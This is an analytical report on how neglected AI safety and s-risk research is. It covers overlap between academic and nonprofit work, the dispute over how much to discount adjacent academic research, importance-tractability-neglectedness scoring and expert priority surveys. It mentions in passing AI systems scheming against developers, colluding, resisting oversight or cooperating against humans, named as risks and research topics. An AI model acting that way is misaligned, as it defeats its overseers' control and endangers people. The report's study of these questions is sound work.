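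Chalkidis and Søgaard also suspect that academics follow the companies' choice of topics, because the companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent. They did not measure this. If they are right, a topic that a large company takes up may soon attract university researchers too, and an estimate of how neglected it is would go out of date faster than company hiring alone would suggest.

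### Shared topics without engagement

A larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), does include nonprofit work. Its 3,555 papers are split about evenly between safety and ethics. The ethics papers come from two conferences. The safety papers include preprints from 35 labs and other groups, among them companies, university centres, and nonprofits such as CLR, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Redwood Research.

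They had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. 95.4 percent of papers do little of either. The scoring is strict, since a safety paper about fairness gets the lowest score for engagement unless it discusses ethics as a field, and a passing citation only raises the score to 2. Still, 60 percent of safety papers and 75 percent of ethics papers never refer to the other field.

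The topics overlap far more than this suggests. Both fields study how to explain what models do, why benchmarks mislead, how people misuse AI, how to govern it and how systems can learn human values, but often for different purposes. On governance, for instance, ethics researchers tend to ask who is accountable for harm, while safety researchers are more concerned with keeping systems reliable. A map based on topics would therefore show a lot of overlap even though there is very little actual exchange between the fields.

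The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed their scores where the explanations convinced them, though some of that increase may come from deferring to the model. But even large errors would leave most papers in the same category.

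Of the 163 papers that engage with the other field or combine the two, only six discuss whether AI systems that are individually safe could be dangerous together, for example because they collude or fail to coordinate. This was the rarest of 15 themes. The count leaves out most research on the subject, because most papers about interacting AI systems never mention AI ethics and so fall outside the 163. Still, it suggests that people who work between the two fields have hardly studied the topic closest to conflict between AIs.

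The wording of safety and ethics papers has grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. This could be a sign of convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it could also be a side effect of AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose sound more similar. Any measure of overlap that compares the language of recent papers will have the same problem.

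### Collaboration between disciplines

Publications show only the collaborations that ended in a paper, so it helps to ask researchers directly. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Those surveyed included 32 technical researchers, 26 who use social science methods, 25 who work on governance and 10 who do philosophical or other conceptual work.

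Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration with other disciplines than social scientists or governance researchers did. The latter two groups did not differ significantly. Of the 93 participants, 77 identified with more than one research area.

The true level of collaboration is probably lower than Bo and colleagues found, because they recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, and people who avoid other disciplines are less likely to attend. There were too few philosophers for the statistical comparison, which is unfortunate because research on AI sentience depends heavily on them. The philosophers rated a lack of collaborators as a bigger obstacle to research with human participants than any other group did.

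About 71 percent of the participants worked at universities and 19 percent at nonprofits. The survey doesn't compare the two groups, but the interviews give some idea of how they interact. Nonprofits often have no ethics board to approve studies with human participants, so one nonprofit policy manager pays for student fellowships at universities instead. Another interviewee thought people in AI safety were probably prejudiced against traditional academia and believed much of the best work had come from elsewhere.

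If a student on one of the fellowships publishes a paper, it will probably list only the university as an affiliation. A study of affiliations would then count it as independent academic work, even though the nonprofit paid for it and may have chosen the question. Acknowledgements and grant databases would show the nonprofit's funding, but none of the studies above used them to trace it.

### How to make the missing comparison

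Someone could compare university and nonprofit research using existing data. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated list of papers, and many of the safety papers come from organisations whose type is easy to look up. The first step would be to label every author by host organisation, with two labels for people who have two jobs. Bibliographic coupling would then show which university papers share the most references with a particular nonprofit's papers, and a reader could check by hand whether the papers' aims also match.

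Overall homophily would be useless for measuring overlap in people, because a group as small as the s-risk researchers barely affects it. A better measure would be the share of the group's co-authors who also belong to it. If s-risk researchers account for 5 percent of the ends of co-authorship links, random pairing would give them 5 percent of their co-authors from within the group. An actual share of 50 percent would be ten times the chance level, but half of their co-authors would still come from outside.

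With so few people, one or two prolific authors could shift the result a lot, so the analyst should repeat the calculation leaving out each of them in turn. The analyst should also include reports and forum posts with named authors. This work might take a few weeks and would cost little compared with a grant of several hundred thousand dollars.

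## How much adjacent academic work should count

Headcounts and shared references don't show how much university research helps with a problem it doesn't target. Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate this for AI safety as a whole in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Leech concluded that academics in neighbouring areas probably contribute about as much as everyone who works explicitly on AI safety, if not more.

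### Leech's argument

In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Leech suspected that estimates like this left out many people who study relevant problems for other reasons.

The people already counted, called dedicated researchers here, worked at nonprofits, on the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, or independently. They did perhaps a third of their work at universities. Leech classifies that third as dedicated rather than academic to avoid counting anyone twice.

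The argument has five steps:

1. Dedicated AI safety is small, even next to a single academic subfield. One 2019 review of the literature covered about 110 researchers.
2. Some work on making AI more capable also makes current systems safer. A system that fails when its input is noisy is unsafe, but it is also a bad product, so people fix it for both reasons.
3. Some work on the safety of current systems will help with far more advanced ones. For example, 6 of 11 proposals for making such systems safe relied on transparency, meaning ways for people to see what a system has learned.
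4. AI safety is therefore less neglected than the headcounts suggest.
5. If trends continue, academia will eventually do much more safety work than the dedicated community.

Few of the people who replied to Leech denied that some overlap exists. They mostly disagreed about its size, which Leech estimates with a formula. It gives the share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety (SR):

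SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- **C** is the share of AI work that aims at capabilities, which means making systems able to do more.
- **S** is the share that aims at short-term safety, the safety of current systems.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
- **SL** is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, which means keeping control of far more advanced AI.

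Leech estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. To illustrate the formula, suppose there are 90,000, with C = 0.8, CS = 0.1, S = 0.05 and SL = 0.2 (these inputs are not Leech's). Then SR = (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.016 + 0.010 = 0.026, and 2.6 percent of 90,000 is 2,340 people.

More than 60 percent of that total comes from capabilities work that happens to help with safety. It depends heavily on CS, which is a guess.

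The data for S are better. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 2 percent of AI research up to 2023 concerned safety, very broadly defined. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences. Safety papers made up 0.3 percent of the papers in 2019 and 8.3 percent in 2026.

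The formula gives 1,800 relevant academics with S = 0.02 and 2,934 with S = 0.083, so a fourfold difference in S changes the result by a factor of only 1.6. SL, which nobody has measured, matters more because it multiplies both halves of the formula, so halving it halves the result.

### The dispute over the discount

Leech assumed that adjacent academic work is 80 percent less effective per unit than work aimed at advanced AI. On that assumption, the 2,340 academics are equivalent to 468 dedicated researchers. If there were 100 dedicated researchers, academics would supply 82 percent of the total value.

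Leech meant 80 percent to be a harsh discount and left out some advantages of academia, such as its influence on policy. But Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the true discount was probably much larger. Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right. Shlegeris's main reason for doubt was that AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) probably requires very focused attention, so people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. Shlegeris guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value.

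If 100 dedicated researchers supply 70 percent of the value and 2,340 academics supply the other 30 percent, the academics together are worth 100 × 30/70, or about 43, dedicated researchers. Each academic therefore counts as about 0.018 of a dedicated researcher, a discount of about 98 percent.

The table shows how the discount changes the result when the other inputs stay the same:

| Discount | Dedicated equivalents of 2,340 academics | Academic share of total value |
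|---|---|---|
| 80% | 468 | 82% |
| 90% | 234 | 70% |
| 95% | 117 | 54% |
| 98% | 47 | 32% |
| 99% | 23 | 19% |

If academic work is discounted by about 96 percent, academics and dedicated researchers contribute equally. So Leech and Shlegeris could agree on the size of academia, the number of dedicated researchers and every other term in the formula, and still disagree about which group does most of the useful work, if one set the discount above 96 percent and the other set it below.

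Neither figure comes from a measurement. I trust Shlegeris's approach somewhat more, because people can compare what two groups have produced, whereas nobody can observe a discount directly. However, the 98 percent discount depends on the figure of 2,340 academics. If only 500 academics did relevant work, the same 70 percent would imply a discount of about 91 percent.

Leech's examples of useful academic work included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour, and adversarial training, in which a system practises on inputs designed to fool it. Shlegeris counted nine examples from two decades, and pointed out that Leech had credited dedicated researchers with two more significant contributions from 2019 alone. Leech answered that he had just happened across the nine. That is fair, but a list meant to show that academia contributes a lot should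 have been more favourable to academia.

Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes if the researcher has never heard of existential risk from AI, and could imagine a reduction of either 10 percent or 98 percent. If it were 98 percent, academia would still deserve attention, because changing academics' aims would be very valuable. If 47 of the 2,340 switched to dedicated work and became as effective as other dedicated researchers, they would contribute about as much as the remaining academics combined.

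### Problems with counting equivalents

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Leech's main point but noted that most other problems also benefit from adjacent work, so AI safety becomes less attractive relative to them only if it benefits more than they do. Another commenter compared AI safety to animal welfare, which remains neglected even though many academics study animals and some of their findings bear on sentience.

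Leech accepted that a uniform effect would leave the ranking of problems unchanged. But people in AI safety also need to know whether thousands of other researchers are about to join them, which a ranking doesn't show.

Another commenter argued that as a field grows, it branches into more directions, so a problem it doesn't target receives a shrinking share of its attention. For example, if a field doubles both its staff and the number of topics it studies, each topic has as many people as before. The commenter thought past academic work had probably helped alignment significantly, but that the discount would rise unless alignment became one of the field's main targets. If the discount does rise, a donor who estimates it from past successes will overestimate what the next thousand academics will add.

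Adding up equivalents also assumes that different kinds of work can replace one another. One commenter said this is true of debate and amplification, two methods of supervising advanced AI, because if one works, it matters less that the other is neglected. But we probably need both robustness and alignment, in which case no amount of academic work on robustness would make up for a lack of work on alignment.

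Many academics, for example, work on formal methods, which are techniques for proving that a program meets a specification. But as another reply noted, nobody knows how to write a formal specification of "doesn't manipulate us". The academics' contribution might be close to zero until someone does the dedicated work of writing one, and large afterwards.

The last objection is that much academic AI research may speed up capabilities at least as much as safety. This is a serious problem for the illustrative calculation, where most of the 2,340 people come from capabilities work. Leech's formula counts their contribution to safety but subtracts nothing for their work bringing dangerous systems closer.

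### Academic safety research since 2020

Leech's prediction that academia would do more safety work has held up well so far. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* tracked a list of safety organisations and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers in the conference data had a link to at least one of them, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Unlike the co-authorship studies in the previous section, this count covers funders named in the acknowledgements, so it includes some university work that nonprofits paid for.

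The search missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations with safety organisations, so it undercounts the links. Even after correcting for this, more than 80 percent of the 2026 papers would have no link. Some of these may come from companies, but universities dominate the wider literature. According to ETO's *AI safety*, eight of the ten organisations with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 were universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

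For the 2026 papers, the break-even discount is 81 percent, almost the same as Leech's assumption. At that discount, each of the 804 papers without a link would be worth 19 percent (150/804) as much as a linked paper, so together they would be worth as much as the 150 linked papers. At a discount of 98 percent, the 804 papers would be worth only 16 linked papers.

This comparison favors academia by leaving out reports, forum posts and papers that never appeared at these conferences, which make up a large part of dedicated research. But it also puts academia at a disadvantage, because all 804 papers are about safety and so probably deserve a smaller discount than the capabilities work in Leech's formula.

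A topic label doesn't guarantee relevance, though. Interpretability is the largest category in the conference data, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers. In the discussion of Leech's post, a commenter who was deploying AI models in hospitals estimated that more than 90 percent of work on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how the models work, and said most of it aimed to increase users' trust. The newer papers may be better, but someone would have to read a sample to find out.

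Academics also concentrate on some problems much more than others. In a 2022 list of open safety problems, Hendrycks rated each problem's neglectedness at one of three levels. He gave the lowest rating to adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes). He gave the highest to honest AI and to making systems averse to gaining power, which only a handful of people were studying. Applying a single discount to all academic work would hide these differences.

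### Universities as hosts

Besides judging how much existing academic work is worth, a donor who wants to fund new work has to decide whether a university is a good place to do it.

The most obvious problem is access to computing power and leading models. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that most AI models run on) at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia.

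The companies also share less about how they build their models. They and other developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, which makes it harder for outsiders to check safety claims. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that academics can have complete formal freedom and still be unable to investigate the systems that matter most.

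How much this matters depends on the project. A philosopher who studies sentience or an economist who studies threats may not need any GPUs. Academics can still study smaller models, and developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, which lets outsiders send a model inputs and read its outputs. *After the Award* (2026) lists several access programmes for external researchers, including one from Anthropic. Moving to a company doesn't always solve the problem, since some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

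Academia's slowness is harder to work around. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field. Academics can avoid most of that delay by posting preprints, but they still have to write the papers. Leech acknowledged that someone who expects very advanced AI soon should not spend the remaining years working their way up in academia.

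People disagree more about publishing incentives. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 forum post, argues that writing for peer review forces researchers to turn vague worries into concrete problems. One reply objected that academics need to publish regularly, so they pick questions they can answer quickly with current systems and avoid the core difficulties. Another suggested that the dedicated community define the problems and academics solve them.

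The record on that last idea is mixed. One commenter pointed out that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal steps a model takes to produce its output, had been a well-defined problem for two years, yet most of the progress had come from outside academia. The post's author replied that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. Both are right about their examples, but SHAP and LIME differ from mechanistic interpretability because they estimate which inputs mattered for a prediction without working out the steps in between.

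Universities have a clearer advantage in supervision. Applications to the mentoring programme MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Universities have many more senior people and are training more specialists. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 percent from 2022 to 2024, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), and the new graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry.

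Shlegeris doubted that these supervisors would have much useful advice about long-term alignment. This worry applies even more to s-risks, which few professors have studied. But a professor can teach a student to design an experiment without sharing the student's reasons for running it. A student might do well to learn methods from a university supervisor and get advice from someone at CLR on which question to study.

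Public money is another advantage, at least in principle. Transformer reported in 2025 that American federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, which left most organisations dependent on private donors. The AI Forge programme suggests that this is changing for interpretability and control, but gives no similar sign for s-risks.

Academics also have good standing with governments. The International AI Safety Report informs policymakers around the world, and 5 of the 11 people in the writing group for its latest update (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) were at universities. Its senior advisers include Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. However, three others in the writing group were from the nonprofits KIRA Center and SaferAI, so a university post is helpful but not essential.

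Perhaps the most underrated benefit is contact with people who disagree. Transformer describes a community in which researchers and funders often live and work together. It cites a paper that warns of groupthink in research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers, and of worried researchers reading too much into ambiguous behaviour. A field of a few dozen people who mostly share suffering-focused values must be at least as vulnerable to groupthink. Sceptical colleagues at a university could catch mistakes that a close-knit nonprofit would miss.

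Donors should be careful about how they give to universities. One reply to the 2022 post warned that a university would accept money for a professorship in AI safety, let its professors do what they would have done anyway, and add "AGI safety" to its press releases. A grant for a particular project under a particular professor is much easier to judge, because the donor can compare it directly with nonprofit projects.

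### Applying the model to s-risks

To use Leech's formula for s-risks, we have to replace SL with the share of short-term safety work that helps prevent s-risks, which is probably much smaller. Most safety research tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users want, and a system could do that while its users threaten one another or run simulations that suffer. Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, similarly says that most alignment research might help people get what they want from AI without helping them work out how to do more good.

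The conference count provides the best available data on topics. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 45 are about multi-agent safety and 2 are about AI welfare, so the two topics closest to s-risks account for 2 percent. This is a rough proxy for the share of safety research that transfers to s-risks, because many multi-agent papers have nothing to do with threats or conflict, while some papers on other topics, such as how models acquire malicious traits, could matter a lot.

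If we use 0.02 instead of 0.2 and keep the other illustrative inputs, the number of relevant academics falls from 2,340 to 234. They are equivalent to 47 dedicated researchers at an 80 percent discount, or about 5 at a 98 percent discount. If 50 people work explicitly on s-risks, adjacent academic work almost doubles the total effort at the lower discount and adds about a tenth at the higher one.

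The discount could even exceed 100 percent, meaning the work does harm. Research that makes AI systems care about almost the right things could increase s-risks through the kind of near miss described at the start of this report. Averaging harmful and helpful work would give a number that describes neither, so it is better to judge each kind of safety research separately.

The formula also leaves out everyone outside computer science. This was harmless for Leech, who only wanted a lower bound, but it matters more for s-risks because economists study bargaining, political scientists study why wars start, and philosophers and biologists study which beings can suffer. Their work may well transfer better than most AI research does, though the comparison with animal welfare is a reason not to count a whole discipline just because a few of its findings are useful.

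Todd expected adjacent work to matter most for problems that look extremely neglected, and s-risks are a clear example. Adding thirty full-time equivalents of adjacent work would hardly change the estimated size of technical AI safety, but would increase the estimated effort on s-risks by more than half. A donor therefore has more reason to estimate carefully how much to discount adjacent work when assessing s-risks than when assessing AI safety as a whole.

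One way to estimate how much adjacent academic work should count is to start from results. CLR's researchers could list the 20 findings they rely on most and note who produced each one. Suppose 6 came from academics doing adjacent work and 14 from dedicated researchers, and all 20 were equally valuable. With 50 dedicated researchers and 234 relevant academics, each academic would be worth 50 × (6/14) ÷ 234, or about 0.09 dedicated researchers, a discount of 91 percent. People remember their colleagues' work better than strangers' work, so someone outside CLR should make a second list.

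## Scoring research areas by the value of one more researcher

Headcounts and discounts matter to a donor because they affect how much good one more researcher would do in each area. People in effective altruism usually estimate this from a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. Giving each of these a score out of ten and multiplying produces a number with no clear meaning. If we define them as ratios instead, most of the units cancel, and what remains is the good done per extra researcher:

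good done / extra researcher = (good done / share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved / percentage increase in researchers) × (percentage increase in researchers / extra researcher)

The first ratio, importance (or the stake), is how much good solving the whole problem would do. The second, tractability, is how much further the field would get with, say, 10 percent more people. The third, neglectedness, is 1 divided by the number of researchers. One more person is a 10 percent increase in a field of 10, but 0.5 percent in a field of 200.

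### A worked example

Suppose area A has 200 researchers and a stake of 10, while area B has 10 researchers and a stake of 4. In both areas, 10 percent more researchers would solve another 1 percent of the problem.

One more researcher in A solves another 0.05 percent of the problem, which does 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 units of good. One more researcher in B solves another 1 percent, which does 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 units. An additional researcher therefore does eight times as much good in B, even though B matters less than half as much as A.

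This example gives both areas the same tractability even though one is twenty times as large. That is correct if returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of the workforce solves the same share of the problem. With *w* researchers, the share solved is then *k* × ln(*w*) plus a constant, and one more researcher adds about *k*/*w*. If *k* is the same in both areas, we can ignore it and compare the stake divided by the number of workers. This gives 10/200 = 0.05 for A and 4/10 = 0.4 for B, so B is again eight times better. (For a whole extra person rather than a tiny increase, the exact lead is 7.6 times.)

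Suppose 300 academics do adjacent work in B, and each contributes 10 percent as much as a dedicated researcher. They add the equivalent of 30 researchers, so B has 40 and its score falls to 4/40 = 0.1, only twice A's. B's score would be five times A's if each academic contributed 2 percent as much as a dedicated researcher, and only 1.1 times A's at 20 percent. Adjacent work in A has to count too. If A had 2,000 adjacent academics, each contributing 10 percent, its score would fall to 10/400 = 0.025, and B's would be four times as high.

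The advice also changes as people follow it. Without any adjacent work, B scores higher than A until it has 80 researchers, when both areas score 0.05. Someone who could assign all 210 researchers from scratch would split them in proportion to the stakes, with 150 in A and 60 in B.

With real headcounts, the formula is most useful for working out what a donor would have to believe to choose one area over another. The 2025 count had 122 FTEs in interpretability and 11 in multi-agent alignment. To fund interpretability over multi-agent alignment as a way to reduce s-risks, a donor would have to believe that its stakes multiplied by its tractability are at least 11 times as high. If the recent $10 million call for multi-agent safety pays for 25 more people, that factor falls to 3.4. Stakes are the least certain input, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how much any line of research would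 reduce s-risks.

The formula also assumes that the newcomer would be equally good at both jobs. An excellent interpretability researcher who would be mediocre at game theory might do better to stay in interpretability, even if game theory is several times more neglected.

### When returns increase

Logarithmic returns are plausible when the first researchers in a field answer the easiest important questions and leave harder ones for later researchers. But a logarithmic curve can't be right for very small fields, because it implies that the first researcher is infinitely valuable.

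A field may instead have increasing returns at first, because its early members have to define the problems, build shared tools and train newcomers before anyone can make much progress. If progress grew with the square of the number of researchers, the value of one more would be proportional to the stake times the number already there. A would then score 10 × 200 = 2,000 and B would score 4 × 10 = 40. A would score 50 times as high as B, reversing the advice.

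No field grows like that forever, but a threshold could have the same effect on a newcomer. Suppose B produces nothing useful until it has 30 people. An eleventh person who joins alone achieves nothing, while a donor who can pay for all 20 missing people might achieve a lot. The donor should then compare adding 20 people to B with adding 20 to A, rather than comparing one more person in each.

S-risk research may be small enough for increasing returns to matter, but a newcomer who can get methods and supervision from a larger field doesn't need s-risk research to grow first. I therefore expect increasing returns to matter more for theoretical questions that only s-risk researchers study than for experiments on language models.

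### How experts score technical research

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew well on two of the three factors. Only 53 did so, about half of them academics.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving an area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of additional targeted investment over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings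 to get a "promise" score out of 25.

These are the top five, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
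| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Each average comes from three to nine ratings, so the exact order means very little. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, the area would have come third, and with a 3 it would have come sixth.

Multi-agent research consistently ranked high. Measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems came 7th, their security 8th, the safety of their interactions 11th, detecting collusion 17th and destabilizing network effects 18th. Each area had five to seven ratings, and respondents agreed unusually closely about multi-agent security. This is some evidence that experts outside the s-risk community consider the subject important and ready for more funding.

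But the theory of cooperation got mixed results. Of the 76 areas with enough ratings to score, work on transparency, unequal information and communication protocols came 16th, while mechanism design and multi-agent communication came 64th. (Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good outcome.) Respondents gave the second area 3.5 for tractability but only 2.8 for importance. The low importance rating may be due to the definition of harm, because the theory might help prevent a war between advanced AI systems but do little to prevent the next disaster with 100 deaths.

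The main problem with using the survey for s-risks is that an area that would prevent a few hundred deaths and one that would prevent suffering on an astronomical scale can both score 5. None of the 105 areas is about whether AI systems can suffer. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to score, including whole-brain emulation (copying a human brain in a computer) and ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. Both could matter for s-risks, since emulated people might suffer and a dictator might use concentrated power to cause suffering.

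The survey has no separate score for neglectedness, but its tractability statement partly covers it. An extra $10 million should make a more visible difference in a field of 10 people than in a field of 1,000. Dividing the promise score by the number of researchers would therefore partly double-count neglectedness. It would also treat the scores as amounts of good done, when they only measure how strongly people agreed with a statement.

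Respondents may also have favored their own topics. O'Brien and colleagues recruited them mainly by inviting people who had published papers in each area, and encouraged them to skip areas they didn't know. This makes sense for judging tractability, but a different group of insiders therefore rated each area. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents scored their own topics too highly.

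The results suggest that returns can increase with scale in some areas. Respondents rated access control for AI models 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and software and hardware supply chain security 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that such areas need larger, multiyear programs. A donor with $10 million might achieve little in them, even if a government with $500 million could achieve a great deal.

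### Lists and rankings

Many experts prefer to agree on priorities without ranking them. In May 2026, researchers and officials met in Singapore to discuss global priorities for AI safety research, and in July they published a consensus document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It sorts the research into four groups: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient. It lists misuse, models whose weights anyone can download, and AI systems that resist oversight as especially urgent.

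The document doesn't score or rank these topics, perhaps because so many companies and governments could only agree on a list that put nobody's priority last. It shows donors which topics have broad support, including tests of how several AI agents behave together, but not which topic should get the next dollar. Broad support may even be a reason to expect other funders to pay for the work.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and civil society, and ranked topics separately by importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems came first for importance but isn't among the six most cost-effective topics. The most cost-effective topic, a shared collection of security tools and guidance, isn't among the ten most important. Ranking topics by importance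 alone would therefore lead to very different choices from ranking them by what a limited budget could achieve.

It also matters who does the scoring. In the same ranking, standards for top-tier security testing came second for cost-effectiveness, and three of the paper's authors, including the lead author, work for a company that sells such testing. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. A survey about s-risks would have a similar problem, because most of the people who know the subject well work for the few organisations that would receive the money.

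### Research that companies would do anyway

Neglectedness depends on future work as well as current work. In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten research areas from 0 to 10 on how much they help with "existential safety", meaning protection from AI risks at least as bad as human extinction. Critch also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected it was likely to be in 2030. The last two columns below multiply helpfulness by neglect, which Critch did not do:

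| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 | Product, 2020 | Product, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for AI systems | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 18 |
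| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. "Neglect" means a lack of technical progress compared with what is needed, not a lack of people. The forecasts are still useful for thinking about timing. Interpretability ranks second by the 2020 product but only joint fifth by the 2030 product, because Critch expected companies to need it for product development. That forecast looks good so far, since interpretability has become one of the largest areas of AI safety.

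Robustness and preference learning score lowest for a similar reason. Companies can't sell AI products that fail when conditions change, and advertisers want to know what people prefer, so companies will fund this research whether or not anyone worried about existential risk works on it. Critch thinks extra progress in these areas mostly lets companies release powerful systems sooner, which leaves society less time to agree on rules for them. He applies the same argument to most alignment research.

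In Critch's view, a company releases its system once it is reliable enough. If the threshold is 90 out of 100, better research helps the company reach 90 sooner but doesn't make the released system more reliable. A commenter disagreed and thought companies probably weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a system once its reliability and speed scores add up to 150. If research raises reliability from 80 to 90, the company can release the system with a speed score of 60 instead of 70, and users get a more reliable system.

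Critch replied that reliability matters so much in practice that one can treat it as the only factor. The commenter also gave a more direct reason to work on alignment: developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to release one that does something nobody wants.

I find the commenter's model more realistic, because companies do release systems with known faults. But Critch's point about commercial demand holds even if the claim about release dates is wrong. If a company would have hired 20 people to solve a problem next year, a donor who pays for one this year mostly makes the solution come sooner. We can include this in the formula by replacing the current number of workers with the number expected by the time the results matter. In the earlier example, B loses its entire lead if companies are about to add 70 researchers.

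We also have to ask which parts of a field companies will pay for. Critch expected that multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems by trial and error in a shared environment, would no longer be neglected by 2030. Companies want it to run large groups of AI agents. Critch thought the most helpful part was cooperation between separately trained agents with competing goals, because it might prevent destructive conflicts, but it could also help AI systems work together against humans. Even if a field grows rapidly, hardly anyone in it may be working on the cases that matter most for s-risks.

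The same reasoning applies to other failures. A company has good reason to stop its models from insulting customers, but less reason to find out whether a model would carry out a threat in a hypothetical war. A donor can ask whether a company would lose money if nobody did a particular project. If so, the company will probably do the work itself.

### AI systems as research assistants

AI agents now do a growing share of research, so the number of people in a field no longer shows how much work gets done. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that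 some of this improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

If agents made everyone twice as productive, the scores would not change. A new researcher would do twice as much work, but so would everyone else in the field, and the percentage increase from adding one person would stay the same. Under logarithmic returns, one more person would still add value equal to the stake divided by the number of workers. The comparison changes if agents help some areas or some kinds of work more than others.

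The success rates vary a great deal by task. The figures for communication, analysis and research infrastructure below come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and the rest from OpenAI:

| Type of work | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
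| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The rates for communication and analysis are among the highest, so agents can help with writing and thinking as well as programming. But explaining an experiment to colleagues is very different from working out whether a proposal would reduce s-risks. Agents still struggle to plan experiments and judge research, according to TechRadar, and their finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to fix. High-level planning was still a rare use of agents in OpenAI's earlier figures, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

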